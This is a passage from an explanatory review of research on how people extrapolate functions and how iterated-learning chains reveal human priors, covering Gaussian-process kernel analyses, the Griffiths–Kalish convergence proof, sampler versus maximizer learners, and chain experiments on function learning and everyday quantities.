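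For these functions, the researchers used the covariance matrices directly. Random curves generated from each group's matrix resembled that group's continuations. This confirms that the matrices capture the answers, but not that they predict new ones, because the researchers computed the matrices from those same answers. Each matrix also covers only the test inputs for one curve, so it cannot show how the same people would continue a different one.

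### A preference for simple curves

Bayes' rule can favor simple functions even when the prior does not. Suppose a simple kind of function could produce 10 data sets and a complex kind could produce 1,000, with each kind equally likely to produce any of its data sets. If both could have produced the actual data, the probability of those data is 1/10 under the simple kind and 1/1,000 under the complex kind. A learner who started with even odds would then consider the simple kind 100 times more probable. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, the same reasoning implies that the next number in the sequence 9, 15, 21 is millions of times more likely to be 27 than 149.5.

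The marginal likelihood of a kernel, or of a whole kind of function, is the probability of the data under it. Because the marginal likelihood can itself favor simple curves, people's preference for them points to a prior only if it goes beyond what the marginal likelihood would produce. To test this, Wilson and colleagues showed people five points and asked them to rank seven curves. One curve had the length scale with the highest marginal likelihood, two were simpler than that one, three were more complex, and one was the true function.

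They collected 200 rankings, 50 for each of four sets of points. The curve that maximized the marginal likelihood came first in 37% of the rankings. The true function and the two simpler curves each came first in 15% to 18%, and the three complex curves rarely did. People also favored the simpler curves more than a ranking by marginal likelihood does, which places one of them last. This preference for simplicity looks quite strong, since Wilson and colleagues showed that choosing a length scale by marginal likelihood already tends to produce curves that are too smooth.

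The same preference appears when people produce the curves themselves. In *Simplicity Bias in the Estimation of Causal Functions*, Little and Shiffrin (2009) showed five graduate students 108 noisy scatterplots each. The plots had 6, 16 or 52 points and came from polynomials of degree 1 to 5 or from sine, tangent or exponential functions. For each plot, the students placed 15 points on what they believed was the true curve. Little and Shiffrin estimated a probability distribution over polynomial degrees for each student. Three students favored sloping lines and two favored flat ones.

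Little and Shiffrin treat this distribution as a direct measurement of each student's prior. But it describes curves the students drew after seeing the data, and their own Bayesian analysis of the plots also favored simple functions in many cases, so some of the simplicity of the students' curves probably came from the plots. Both analyses also leave extrapolation mostly untested, since the plots included only a small region beyond the data.

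In *Function estimation*, Little, Shiffrin and Laham (2024) repeated the exercise on paper with 177 psychology students and 24 scatterplots. They fitted a squared exponential kernel to each curve, and the kernel's length scale was longer for smoother curves. The students drew smoother curves through 24 points than through 6, and smoother curves when the points came from a line than from a quadratic or a cubic. But some students followed the overall trend where others followed the points up and down.

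Little and colleagues use the kernel only to measure the shape of the drawings, not to model how the students reasoned. They chose this kernel over a polynomial one partly because hand movements bend lines that people meant to draw straight. The length scale of a drawing may therefore differ from the length scale of a prior, even though both come from the same formula.

### Curves built from parts

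People continue waves, and waves that climb, which smoothness alone doesn't explain. Combinations of kernels can represent such functions. Adding two kernels describes the sum of two independent functions, such as a trend plus a wave. Multiplying a periodic kernel, which correlates values a full cycle apart, by a squared exponential kernel describes a wave whose shape changes gradually.

In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016), Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed that people understand functions as combinations of simpler building blocks. Their compositional model can add or multiply up to three kernels, each of them linear, periodic or squared exponential. They tested it against a squared exponential kernel alone and against a spectral mixture, which is flexible but has no separate parts for trends and cycles.

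In one experiment, 52 people saw the beginnings of 20 functions and chose the best of three continuations for each. They chose the compositional continuation 69% of the time, the spectral mixture 17% and the squared exponential 14%. The functions came from compositional kernels, which favored the compositional continuation. When 65 other people saw functions from a spectral mixture, they still chose the compositional continuation 68% of the time and the spectral-mixture continuation 32%. Another 50 people rated compositional functions as easier to predict than spectral-mixture functions that were similar on several statistical measures.

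Schulz and colleagues also had 51 people choose repeatedly between the continuation they had last accepted and a new one. If people choose in the right proportions, the continuations they accept eventually follow their posterior. There were eight functions with 30 choices each, and the researchers analyzed the last five. How often people accepted each combination of kernels correlated at 0.91 with how well that combination explained the data (its marginal likelihood). The correlation was 0.83 for real data shown without labels, including airline passenger numbers and searches for the pop group Wham!. However, every continuation came from the compositional model, so this experiment could not have revealed a preference for anything else.

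In a further experiment, 36 people had more freedom because they drew the curves themselves, through noisy points and across two regions without any. When extrapolating beyond the data, they drew curves that were on average 84 units from the compositional model's prediction, 98 from the squared exponential's and 110 from the spectral mixture's. When they interpolated across the gap between data, the squared exponential predicted their curves about as well as the compositional model, with distances of 56 and 58 units respectively.

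The results of the drawing experiment favor the compositional model over two specific rivals, but all the functions in the experiment came from compositional kernels, which gave that model an advantage. Still, a prior with a periodic part can account for the people in the previous section who turned a V into a zigzag, while the mixture of lines, quadratics and smooth curves cannot.

### Whether the answers reveal a prior

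Recovering one kernel from many people's curves requires treating all the curves as draws from a single distribution. Wilson and colleagues say this assumption is not entirely correct but justify it by their interest in the biases people share. How much it distorts the result depends on how people differ. If half the participants in the V task extended the V and half continued the zigzag, all with certainty, a Gaussian process fitted to the pooled answers would describe a single, very unsure person.

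Wilson and colleagues partly avoided this by sorting the sawtooth and staircase continuations into groups. But even within a group, people may differ for reasons that have little to do with their expectations about functions. In *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, a large online sample judged trends in noisy graphs. Measured sensitivity to the trend ranged from 0.20 to 3.18 across the middle 95% of people and was higher among those who reported knowing more statistics.

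The method also assumes that people sample functions in proportion to their posterior probability. If everyone had the same prior and always chose the most probable function instead, they would all draw the same curve however unsure they were, and the method would wrongly imply that they were certain. If each person imagined four possible functions and drew the average, their curves would have a quarter of the variance that sampling produces.

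Repeated choices by the same person can help separate that person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. León-Villagrá, Klar and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Representation of Linear Functions*, trained people on 25 lines whose slopes and intercepts varied either a little or a lot. Each person then made 240 choices between pairs of lines, using the same accept-or-replace procedure as in the experiment by Schulz and colleagues. People who had learned to expect more variety should have accepted a wider range of lines. They accepted a wider range of intercepts, with an average standard deviation of 0.31 after the more varied training and 0.26 after the less varied training. The difference for slopes, 0.55 against 0.49, could have been due to chance.

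Many of the resulting distributions had several peaks, which a single bell curve cannot represent. But the evidence is weak. The researchers excluded 262 of the 454 participants, mostly because their choices had not settled, and accepted the rest under a much looser standard than statisticians normally use. Each person's choices formed three separate sequences that started from very different slopes, so some of the peaks may reflect only those starting points.

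Finally, nearly all these studies showed people whole graphs, whereas classic function-learning experiments present one example at a time. Graphs may themselves bias people's responses. Little and colleagues cite early experiments in which people drew a line by eye through a cloud of points, and their lines were closer to the cloud's long axis than to the line that best predicts outputs from inputs. Memory could also explain why people extrapolate complex patterns from graphs but mostly straight lines from examples shown one at a time.

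*Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* (León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas, 2018) tested these explanations with 322 people and three functions: a line, a quadratic and a wave. Some participants saw a scatterplot that filled up as they learned, others saw a scatterplot where each point vanished after they entered it, and the rest saw pairs of bars, as in the classic experiments. After 40 training examples, everyone made 40 predictions outside the training range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.10 when the points stayed visible. It was 0.19 both when they vanished and with bars, so the graph format made no detectable difference.

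This suggests that people bring much the same prior to both tasks but rely on it more when they have forgotten some of the data. The detailed results fit this account less well. León Villagrá and colleagues modeled forgetting by giving a Gaussian process only the last five examples. Its prior was close to that of Lucas and colleagues, with a periodic kernel added. For the wave, this model predicted mostly straight lines, but many people who could no longer see the points continued with ups and downs. When all the points stayed visible, the full model continued the quadratic almost straight, while people bent it upward. Either the model's prior gives lines too much weight, or people remember the general shape of a function better than its individual points. A neural network with all its examples in the prompt is also more comparable to people who can see the whole graph.

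## Why a chain of learners should converge on their shared prior

The curves people draw reflect both their prior and the data an experimenter gave them, and separating the two requires a model. Iterated learning instead uses a chain in which each learner infers a hypothesis from data and uses it to produce new data for the next learner, so the influence of the starting data fades. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of each hypothesis appearing in the chain converges to its prior probability. An experimenter could then measure a prior by counting outcomes, without first guessing its form. The conditions for this result are hard to meet. Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis can turn a prior probability of 0.6 into a long-run share of 0.95, and a few learners with strong opinions can dominate a chain.

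### The chain and the proof

Simon Kirby introduced the iterated learning model in 2001 to study how languages change as people learn them from one another. Each learner sees only the data that the previous learner produced. Each learner's hypothesis therefore depends on the previous learner's hypothesis and on nothing earlier, so the sequence of hypotheses is a Markov chain.

Write q(i | j) for the probability that a learner adopts hypothesis i when the previous learner held hypothesis j. The previous learner could have produced many different data sets, so q adds up the routes from j to i through each of them:

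q(i | j) = Σ_d P(i | d) P(d | j)

Here P(d | j) is the probability that someone who holds j produces the data d, and P(i | d) is the probability that someone who sees d adopts i.

A stationary distribution is a distribution over outcomes that a chain stays in once it gets there. Successive learners may still adopt different hypotheses, but the probability of each hypothesis stays the same from one learner to the next.

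Griffiths and Kalish first considered samplers, learners who pick hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. To show that the prior is stationary for them, suppose that the current learner holds each hypothesis j with its prior probability P(j). The probability that the next learner holds hypothesis i is then

Σ_j Σ_d P(i | d) P(d | j) P(j)

which covers every hypothesis the current learner might hold and every data set that might come from it. Since P(i | d) does not depend on j, it can move outside the sum over j:

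Σ_d P(i | d) Σ_j P(d | j) P(j)

The inner sum is P(d), the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the expression becomes

Σ_d P(i | d) P(d)

Because the next learner is a sampler, P(i | d) is the posterior probability, which Bayes' rule gives as P(d | i) P(i) / P(d). The P(d) in the denominator cancels the other one and leaves

P(i) Σ_d P(d | i)

A learner who holds i must produce some data set, so the remaining sum is 1 and the result is P(i). The next learner therefore holds i with the prior probability of i, as the current learner did.

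The two P(d) terms cancel only if the learners share a prior and know how likely each hypothesis is to produce each data set. One term is how often the data d actually occur in the chain, and the other comes from the next learner's use of Bayes' rule.

The proof shows that a chain stays at the prior once it gets there. By a standard theorem about Markov chains, it will get there from any starting point, as long as it cannot get stuck along the way. Informally, this is because the prior influences every learner, while the starting data directly influence only the first. The chain converges to the prior regardless of how much data each learner sees or how similar the hypotheses are. Griffiths and Kalish also showed that in very large populations where everyone learns from a randomly chosen member, the share of people who hold each hypothesis converges to its prior probability.

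### What the learners produce

Experimenters usually see the learners' answers and not their hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the data converge too, to the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of data you get by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then generating data from it.

Suppose everyone in a chain has the earlier priors of 0.9 for the line and 0.1 for the function that goes flat, and reports the other function's value 5% of the time. In the long run, the answer to an input of 100 will be 100 with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. An experimenter who ignored the errors would slightly underestimate the preference for the line.

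This result also applies to learners who give each possible answer its average probability across all hypotheses instead of settling on one, but not to a learner who averages the two functions' answers and says 97, which neither function predicts.

Statisticians already knew this procedure as Gibbs sampling, which they use to sample from distributions that are too complicated to sample from directly. To sample pairs of a hypothesis and a data set, they start anywhere, draw a new hypothesis given the current data, draw new data given that hypothesis, and repeat. In iterated learning with people, each learner carries out one round of these steps by drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and then drawing data from that hypothesis. The pairs eventually follow the joint distribution P(d | h) P(h), so the hypotheses taken alone follow the prior and the data taken alone follow the prior predictive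 distribution.

The accept-or-replace choices in the experiments by Schulz and colleagues belong to the same family of methods as iterated learning, but they lead to a posterior because people see the same function throughout. In iterated learning, no data stay fixed along the chain, so it converges on the prior.

### Two languages with numbers

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the theorem with learners who choose between two languages after seeing a single input and its output. Suppose language 1 has a prior probability of 0.6, and speakers give the correct output for their language with probability 0.95 and the wrong one otherwise. The two languages have the same correct output for half of the inputs, just as the line and the function that goes flat have the same values up to 70.

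A learner who sees one of these uninformative inputs is left with the prior and adopts language 1 with probability 0.6. If the input is informative and the output fits language 1, that probability rises to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.02), or 0.966. If the output fits language 2, it falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.38), or 0.073. Someone who learns from a speaker of language 2 therefore adopts language 1 with probability

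0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.966 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.073 = 0.359

The same calculation gives a probability of 0.239 for a switch from language 1 to language 2. In the long run, switches in the two directions must be equally common. That happens when language 1 has a share of 0.60, since 0.60 × 0.239 and 0.40 × 0.359 are both about 0.14. A single long chain keeps switching between the languages, staying with language 1 for about four learners at a time on average and with language 2 for about three.

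The distance from the long-run share shrinks by the same factor with each learner, here 1 − 0.359 − 0.239, or 0.40. If the first learner speaks language 1, the probability of language 1 for the next four is 0.76, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.61. If the first speaks language 2, it is 0.36, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.58. (With more than two hypotheses, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities plays the role of this factor.)

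Chains converge more slowly when the data are more informative, because learners then copy their teachers more faithfully. In the example, it takes three learners to close nine-tenths of the initial gap. It would take 11 if every input distinguished the languages, and about 550 if speakers also made errors only one time in a thousand.

More data per learner slows a chain's convergence in the same way. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) analyzed this for a category that varies along one dimension. Suppose learners expect the average length of a kind of leaf to be 50 mm, with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and expect individual leaves to vary around that average with a standard deviation of another 10 mm. A learner who sees m leaves estimates an average that is 1/(m + 1) of the way from the mean of those leaves to 50 mm. If a chain starts with leaves that average 90 mm and each learner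 sees one leaf, the expected length falls to about 51 mm after five learners. If each learner sees ten leaves, it falls only to about 75 mm. An experimenter who can run only short chains should therefore show each learner few examples.

### Learners who always pick the favorite

A maximizer always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the same two-language chain, maximizers always adopt language 1 after an uninformative input, while samplers do so 60% of the time. Maximizers adopt language 2 only after an informative input with an output that fits language 2. When the teacher speaks language 1, such an output requires an error, so the learner switches to language 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. When the teacher speaks language 2, the learner switches to language 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The long-run share of language 1 is therefore 0.525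 / (0.525 + 0.025), or about 0.95.

| | Samplers, half the inputs informative | Maximizers, half the inputs informative | Samplers, all inputs informative | Maximizers, all inputs informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from language 2 to 1 | 0.359 | 0.525 | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| Switch from language 1 to 2 | 0.239 | 0.025 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| Long-run share of language 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
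| Share of the gap left after each learner | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

When every input is informative, a single example always outweighs the prior for maximizers. The chain then switches languages only because of errors. These are equally likely in both directions, so language 1 has a long-run share of 0.50 even though the prior favors it.

With maximizers, any prior for language 1 between 0.5 and 0.95 would give the same shares as 0.6, so an experimenter could not tell a learner with a slight preference from one who is nearly certain. Above 0.95, a single contrary example is never enough to make a learner choose language 2, so language 2 disappears.

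Learners could also fall in between, for example by squaring the posterior probabilities and then choosing in proportion to the squares. They would pick the most probable language more often than samplers do, but not every time. With half the inputs informative, their long-run share of language 1 would be 0.68.

Griffiths and Kalish have a less exact result for maximizers in general than for samplers. They show that a chain of maximizers is equivalent to stochastic EM, a statistical algorithm that searches for the most probable hypothesis using randomly drawn data. This suggests that the outcomes will cluster around the peak of the prior and spread out more when learners switch hypotheses more often.

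### Weak preferences and strong regularities

The difference between samplers and maximizers matters for a long-running argument about whether a property shared by all languages, such as regularity, means that people have a strong innate expectation of it. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) showed that a weak innate expectation may be enough, because cultural transmission can magnify it.

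In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths (2006) worked through a small case. A language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, so there are 256 possible languages. The classes are like groups of English verbs that form the past tense in the same way. A completely regular language puts all four meanings in one class (aaaa), and a completely irregular one puts each in a different class (abcd).

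The prior is easiest to understand one meaning at a time. If n meanings already have classes and nⱼ of them are in class j, the next meaning joins class j with probability

(nⱼ + α) / (n + 4α)

A larger α weakens the preference for classes already in use. With α = 10, the second meaning joins the first one's class with probability 11/41, or 0.27, compared with 0.24 for each of the other classes. A given regular language is then only 1.7 times as probable as a given completely irregular one.

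Dowman and colleagues calculated where a chain of maximizers ends up when each learns from 10, 6 or 3 examples, with an error rate of 0.05. The table shows their results, totaled over all the languages of each type.

| | aaaa | aaab | aabb | aabc | abcd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (and samplers) | 2.3% | 21% | 15% | 53% | 8% |
| Maximizers, 10 examples | 58% | 36% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Maximizers, 6 examples | 70% | 27% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
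| Maximizers, 3 examples | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Completely regular languages make up 2.3% of the prior but more than half of the outcomes, and 84% of the outcomes when learners see the least data. Linguists call the limit on how much data each learner sees the bottleneck. In his *Simulating Language* lecture slides, Kirby compares a strong preference for regularity (α = 1) with a very weak one (α = 40). A given regular language is 24 times as probable as a given completely irregular one under the strong prior, but only 1.16 times as probable under the weak prior. The chains still become about equally regular under both priors.

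The outcome also depends on which examples learners see. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more frequent, irregular forms survived mostly for the frequent meanings. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs are all irregular in the past tense.

With maximizers, a chain may show which hypotheses learners prefer but not how strongly they prefer them, and even the order can be wrong. In the prior, any particular language of type aabb is slightly more probable than one of type aabc. With six examples per learner the order is reversed, and with three examples aabb never occurs. This is because three examples show at most three of the four meanings. If two of those share a class and the third does not, putting the unseen meaning in the larger class always gives a more probable language than aabb.

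The languages that learners end up speaking also depend on how the prior divides its probability. Griffiths and Kalish simulated languages with four meanings and four utterances. Four of the languages were compositional, with each part of an utterance standing for part of the meaning. The other 256 were holistic, with an arbitrary utterance for each meaning. The prior gave each group a total of 0.5, so a single compositional language had a probability of 0.125 and a single holistic one about 0.002. Samplers spoke holistic languages about half the time, but maximizers who saw only one example never did. A maximizer compares individual hypotheses, so a large group of individually improbable ones can disappear.

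Are people closer to samplers or to maximizers? Griffiths and Kalish point out that people often match probabilities: if one option is right 70% of the time, they tend to choose it about 70% of the time instead of always. Smith (2011), in *Learning Bias, Cultural Evolution of Language*, reports that sampling models have fitted human data well in several studies. But he also describes an argument that evolution should have favored maximizing in language, because speakers benefit from arriving at the same language as everyone else, and maximizers who see the same data are more likely to do so. The answer may well differ between tasks. (A language model that always gives its most probable answer behaves like a maximizer whatever people do.)

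Comparing chains that give each learner different amounts of data partly tests whether the learners are samplers with a shared prior. For such learners, the amount of data affects how fast the chain converges but not the final distribution. If chains with three examples per learner and chains with ten converge to different distributions, their members are not all samplers with the same prior. If they converge to the same distribution, maximizing becomes less likely, though the amount of data has very little effect on the outcome for some maximizers.

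### Mixed populations

Navarro, Perfors and colleagues showed in *When extremists win* that a chain of people with different priors generally does not reveal the average prior. They simulated learners who hear ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and then produce ten of their own. Half had a weak prior and expected 67% of sentences to follow the rule, while the rest had a strong prior and expected 9%. The chain settled at 27%, below the average of 38%.

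The reason is that the learners differ in how much they yield. In this model, a prior works like a number of sentences that the learner has already heard. The weak prior is worth three sentences, two of which follow the rule, and the strong prior is worth 11, one of which does. If a proportion x of the ten new sentences follow the rule, the proportions that the two kinds of learner produce are, on average,

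(2 + 10x) / 13 and (1 + 10x) / 21

Setting x equal to the average of these two expressions gives 0.27. At that point, the learners with the weak prior follow the rule 36% of the time, compared with 67% in a chain of their own. Those with the strong prior follow it 17.5% of the time, compared with 9% in a chain of their own. Neither group's answers match its prior, and the distortion is greater for the group with the weak prior.

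A small minority with strong priors can sway the whole chain. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had no preference and 5% strongly favored the rule, yet the chain ended up following the rule almost 80% of the time, and almost always when the learners were maximizers. Giving each learner more data only slows the chain down when the learners are samplers with a shared prior, but in a mixed chain it gives those with strong priors more influence over the rest.

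Navarro and colleagues also simulated chains using real people's answers. Before Australia's 2016 election, they asked 196 Americans and 124 Australians who would win, telling them that a tipsy but well-informed friend had suggested one of four names. Sixty percent of the Americans followed the friend, while 58% of the Australians chose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend suggested. To simulate a chain, the researchers drew from these answers and passed each one on as the next person's advice. Turnbull was the most common answer even when only 10% to 20% of the people in the chains were Australian.

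The chain made up only of Americans settled on 42% for Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, although other Americans who assigned probabilities directly had given him 23% on average. The Americans may have differed among themselves, they may not have sampled, or they may have interpreted the friend's advice differently than the model assumes. Navarro and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot be confident that a chain has revealed a real bias unless they can check in some other way that participants share it.

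As one possible remedy, they suggest fitting a model of learning to the pairs of inputs and answers instead of relying on the chain's final state. Another is to have one person fill every position in the chain, but that person must not remember earlier answers or change their expectations along the way. This is easy with a neural network, because every learner can be a copy of the same model.

Mixing learners with different priors does not always shift the average. When Navarro and colleagues gave simulated learners opposing biases of equal strength, the extremes canceled out. But the learners' answers still became more alike than their priors were, so the spread of answers understated how much the priors differed.

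### Learners who misjudge where the data come from

Even when learners have identical priors, the chain can fail to converge on that prior if they are wrong about how the data arose. Navarro and colleagues imagine jurors who each see the previous juror's vote. Each juror starts with a 0.6 probability that the plaintiff is right, treats the previous vote as 90% reliable evidence, and then votes by sampling from their posterior. A juror who sees a vote for the defendant votes for the plaintiff with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or 0.14. A juror who sees a vote for the plaintiff votes for the defendant with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.54), or 0.07. The long-run share of votes for the plaintiff is therefore 0.67, higher than the prior of 0.60.

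The jurors mistakenly treat the previous juror's vote as new information, even though that juror saw the same trial. Suppose instead that each juror reached a verdict and then wrote down the wrong one a tenth of the time. The assumption of 90% reliability would now be correct, and the verdicts the jurors reached, before any errors in writing them down, would settle at 0.60, as the theorem requires.

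With continuous quantities, a mistake of this kind may distort only the spread of the learners' estimates. Suppose the learners in the leaf example see one leaf each and believe that leaves vary by 5 mm, when the leaves they pass on vary by 10 mm. Their estimates still center on 50 mm, but with a standard deviation of about 15 mm instead of the prior's 10 mm, so the prior looks wider than it is. Participants would make this mistake if they took another person's rough guesses for accurate measurements.

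Learning from several people at once can also keep a chain from reflecting the prior. Smith found that if learners have several teachers but look for a single language that explains everything they hear, one language comes to dominate, and which one depends mostly on how common each was at the start. Burkett and Griffiths found, as Smith also describes, that the chain reflects the prior again if learners allow that their teachers may speak different languages and learn a distribution over languages instead of a single one.

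The theorem also assumes that all the data come from other learners. Perfors and Navarro showed in 2014 that if people also keep receiving information from the world, a chain moves toward something closer to their posterior given that information. In the laboratory, experimenters can avoid this by giving each participant only the previous person's answers.

### Chains that get stuck

Suppose the two languages give different outputs for every input and speakers never make errors. A learner can then always identify the teacher's language, so the chain keeps its first language forever. Each language is an absorbing state, which a chain can enter but never leave. The prior is still a stationary distribution, but so is every other distribution over the two languages, and the outcome depends only on the first language. A chain also fails to converge if every learner adopts the language its teacher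 did not speak, because the chain then alternates between the two.

A chain that avoids both problems is ergodic, meaning that every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not return to a hypothesis only on a fixed cycle. Samplers easily satisfy this condition when there is some noise or when hypotheses overlap. Maximizers who produce their data without errors are much more likely to get stuck, because the chain cannot leave a hypothesis that is always the most probable one given the data it produces.

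In practice, a very slow chain is as bad as a stuck one. The chain that needs about 550 learners to close nine-tenths of the gap is ergodic, but after 20 learners, they would almost certainly still be speaking the language it began with. Showing each learner fewer examples would speed up convergence, as would adding noise that the learners know about. Experimenters can also start several chains from very different data and check whether they end up with the same distribution. If they don't, the starting data still matter. If they do, the chains may still not have reached a prior, because chains of maximizers and mixed chains can pass this check too.

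## Chain experiments with people on functions, quantities and memories

In 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described serial reproduction, a procedure in which each person in a chain sees a story or picture and reproduces it from memory for the next person. Smith (2025) explains in *Iterated Learning* that Bartlett wanted to know how the material changed as people left some things out and added others. Bartlett concluded that the reproductions drift toward what the people in the chain already expect.

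Bartlett's materials could not test that conclusion. It is hard to measure how much two versions of a story differ, and nobody had established beforehand what people expected of these stories. Bartlett could therefore say that any final version was what people had expected.

A real test needs material for which people's expectations are known from another source. Later researchers have used functions that people are known to learn easily, everyday quantities with a known distribution, coins that most people assume are fair, and sizes that the experimenters had taught. In these cases, chains have mostly ended close to the known expectations. But a chain can also end there because people forget most of what they saw, or have a habitual way of answering when they have no idea.

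### Functions passed from student to student

In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky ran chains of 288 psychology students on function learning, where earlier experiments had shown that people favor rising lines. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal blue bar, whose length stood for x, and used a slider to set the height of a vertical red bar, which stood for y. Both values were on an unmarked scale from 1 to 100.

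Each student had 50 training trials, each with a different value of x. After each answer, a yellow bar showed the correct height, and students who were more than 5 units off had to correct the red bar before going on. Students then did 50 test trials without feedback, half with values of x from training and half with new ones. Their test answers became the next student's training examples, though no student knew their answers would be passed on.

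The first student in each chain learned the rising line y = x, the falling line y = 101 − x, a U-shaped curve, or random pairs of numbers. The researchers ran eight chains of nine students from each starting point.

Of the 32 chains, 28 reached a rising line, usually within a few students. Three ended on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student. The chains that started with the rising line kept it throughout. All eight chains that started with the falling line passed it on at least once, and so did three of the other chains.

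Kalish and colleagues concluded that the prior gives most of its probability to rising lines and some to falling ones. They did not claim to have mapped the whole prior, because they would have needed much more data to confirm that the chains had reached their stationary distribution and to work out its details. The starting data may still have influenced responses after nine students. Two of the eight chains that began with a falling line also ended with one, while only one of the other 24 chains ended with a falling line.

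Even if the chains had converged, 28 out of 32 would not mean that rising lines have a prior probability of 88%, because people who always choose the most probable function given the examples could produce the same share from a much weaker preference. The experiment also provides little evidence about extrapolation, because the training values were spread over the whole scale. It shows which functions people settle on when they have seen 50 examples once each and cannot remember them all.

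### Changing the instructions and the participants

Ferdinand and Zuidema, in *An experiment in iterated function learning*, repeated the experiment online in Amsterdam, starting every chain from random pairs. Five of their eight chains reached a rising line, after 2.4 people on average, and one of the others seemed to be moving toward a falling line. The chains had only about four people each. Ferdinand and Zuidema also stopped some chains once two people in a row had produced a rising line, so those chains could not have moved away from it.

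In seven more chains, Ferdinand and Zuidema told participants that some of the training pairs would be random. They expected these chains to settle faster, because people who trust their data less should rely more on their prior. Three chains reached a rising line and one a falling line, which is too few to tell whether the instructions made a difference. One participant did report remembering the instruction about random pairs and deciding to stick with an early hunch.

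The researchers also ran one chain of nine graduate students in logic and cognitive science, who knew that the experiment was about learning functions. The chain never approached a rising line. The first student could not decide between y = 2x and y = x/2 and used both. The next two concluded that the relationship had two rules and passed both on. Later students found other patterns, and the last two used the same rules, which divided the blue bars into categories by length.

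The graduate students may have had a different prior from the psychology students, or they may have remembered more and tried harder, so that the data influenced them more. The two groups also had different instructions, and one chain is not enough to separate these explanations. Ferdinand and Zuidema deliberately avoided suggesting in any of their instructions that the relationship was simple or continuous, and they think this is why their participants considered more kinds of function than Kalish and colleagues' participants did. If so, the outcome of a chain can change with the task as well as with the people.

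Their questionnaires also revealed a possible response habit, as three participants who had no idea what the relationship was had simply made the red bar as long as the blue one. In the original experiment, the longest blue bar was 30 cm and the tallest red bar 25 cm, so anyone who did this would have produced a line with a slope of 1.2 that went flat at an x of about 83. Kalish and colleagues measured convergence by correlation with y = x, and the correlation for this line would still have been close to 1.

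One such person may permanently change a chain, because the next person then receives a tidy rising line that is easy to learn. Under Griffiths and Kalish's broad definition, this habit would be part of the prior, but it might disappear if the quantities were shown as numbers on a page. The habit can't fully explain the preference for rising lines, because people also rated such relationships as more probable when Brehmer asked them directly.

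*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* raises a related problem for chains in general. Material may survive because it is easier to store in memory or because people tend to guess it when memory fails. Rising lines, for example, are both easy to learn and a likely guess.

### Everyday quantities

A stronger test is possible when the correct prior is a fact about the world. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a man of 39 would live, or how much money a movie would make in total given its earnings so far. The median answers were close to those Bayes' rule gives when the prior is the true distribution of life spans or movie earnings. But each person answered only one question about each quantity, and Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out in 2008 that a crowd could produce these medians even if each member remembered only two examples.

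Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested this with chains inside a single person. Their 35 participants in Australia and the United States each made 20 predictions about each of eight quantities, in mixed order. A participant who said that a man would live to 80 would later get another question about life span, with an age that the computer had drawn at random between 0 and 80. (Zhu and Griffiths later gave GPT-4 chains of this kind.)

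Because every age up to the life span is equally likely to come up, the probability density of any particular age is 1/total. Bayes' rule then gives, for every total at least as large as the age t,

P(total | t) ∝ P(total) / total

Suppose a participant thinks that half of all men die at 60 and half at 80. For a man of any age below 60, the posterior probabilities are 0.57 for 60 and 0.43 for 80. A sampler whose last answer was 60 will always get an age below 60, and will switch to 80 with probability 0.43. A sampler whose last answer was 80 will get an age below 60 three-quarters of the time and then answer 60 with probability 0.57, so it also switches with probability 0.43. The two answers therefore become equally common, as they are in the prior.

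A maximizer with the same prior would answer 60 for any age up to 60, so a chain that reached 60 would stay there. The chain would also get stuck with someone who remembers only two life spans. In the model of Mozer and colleagues, a person who remembers men who died at 70 and 89 answers 70 for every age below 70. Once the chain reaches 70, all later ages are below 70, so the answer never changes.

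By the fourth prediction at the latest, the participants' answers no longer depended detectably on the starting value. Lewandowsky and colleagues pooled everyone's last ten answers about each quantity. They compared these with the answers that a sampler with the true distribution as its prior would have given to the same questions, and with the predictions of the two-example model. The table shows the typical distance between the distributions in each quantity's own units.

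| Quantity | True distribution | Sampler with the true prior | Two remembered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie earnings | many small values, a few huge ones | 34.6 | 125.2 |
| Lengths of poems | many small values, a few huge ones | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Life spans | bell curve | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Reigns of pharaohs | one peak and a long tail | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Movie running times | bell curve | 10.7 | 18.6 |
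| Baking times of cakes | irregular | 7.0 | 10.9 |

(The researchers left out waiting times, whose true distribution is unknown, and the lengths of marriages, which differ too much between the two countries.)

The sampler did much better overall, although the two-example model was slightly ahead for poems and life spans. When the researchers compared people's answers directly with the true distributions, the match was looser. The spread was wrong for pharaohs' reigns and movie earnings, and the shape seemed to be off for running times and cakes. So people's priors match the true distributions roughly but not exactly.

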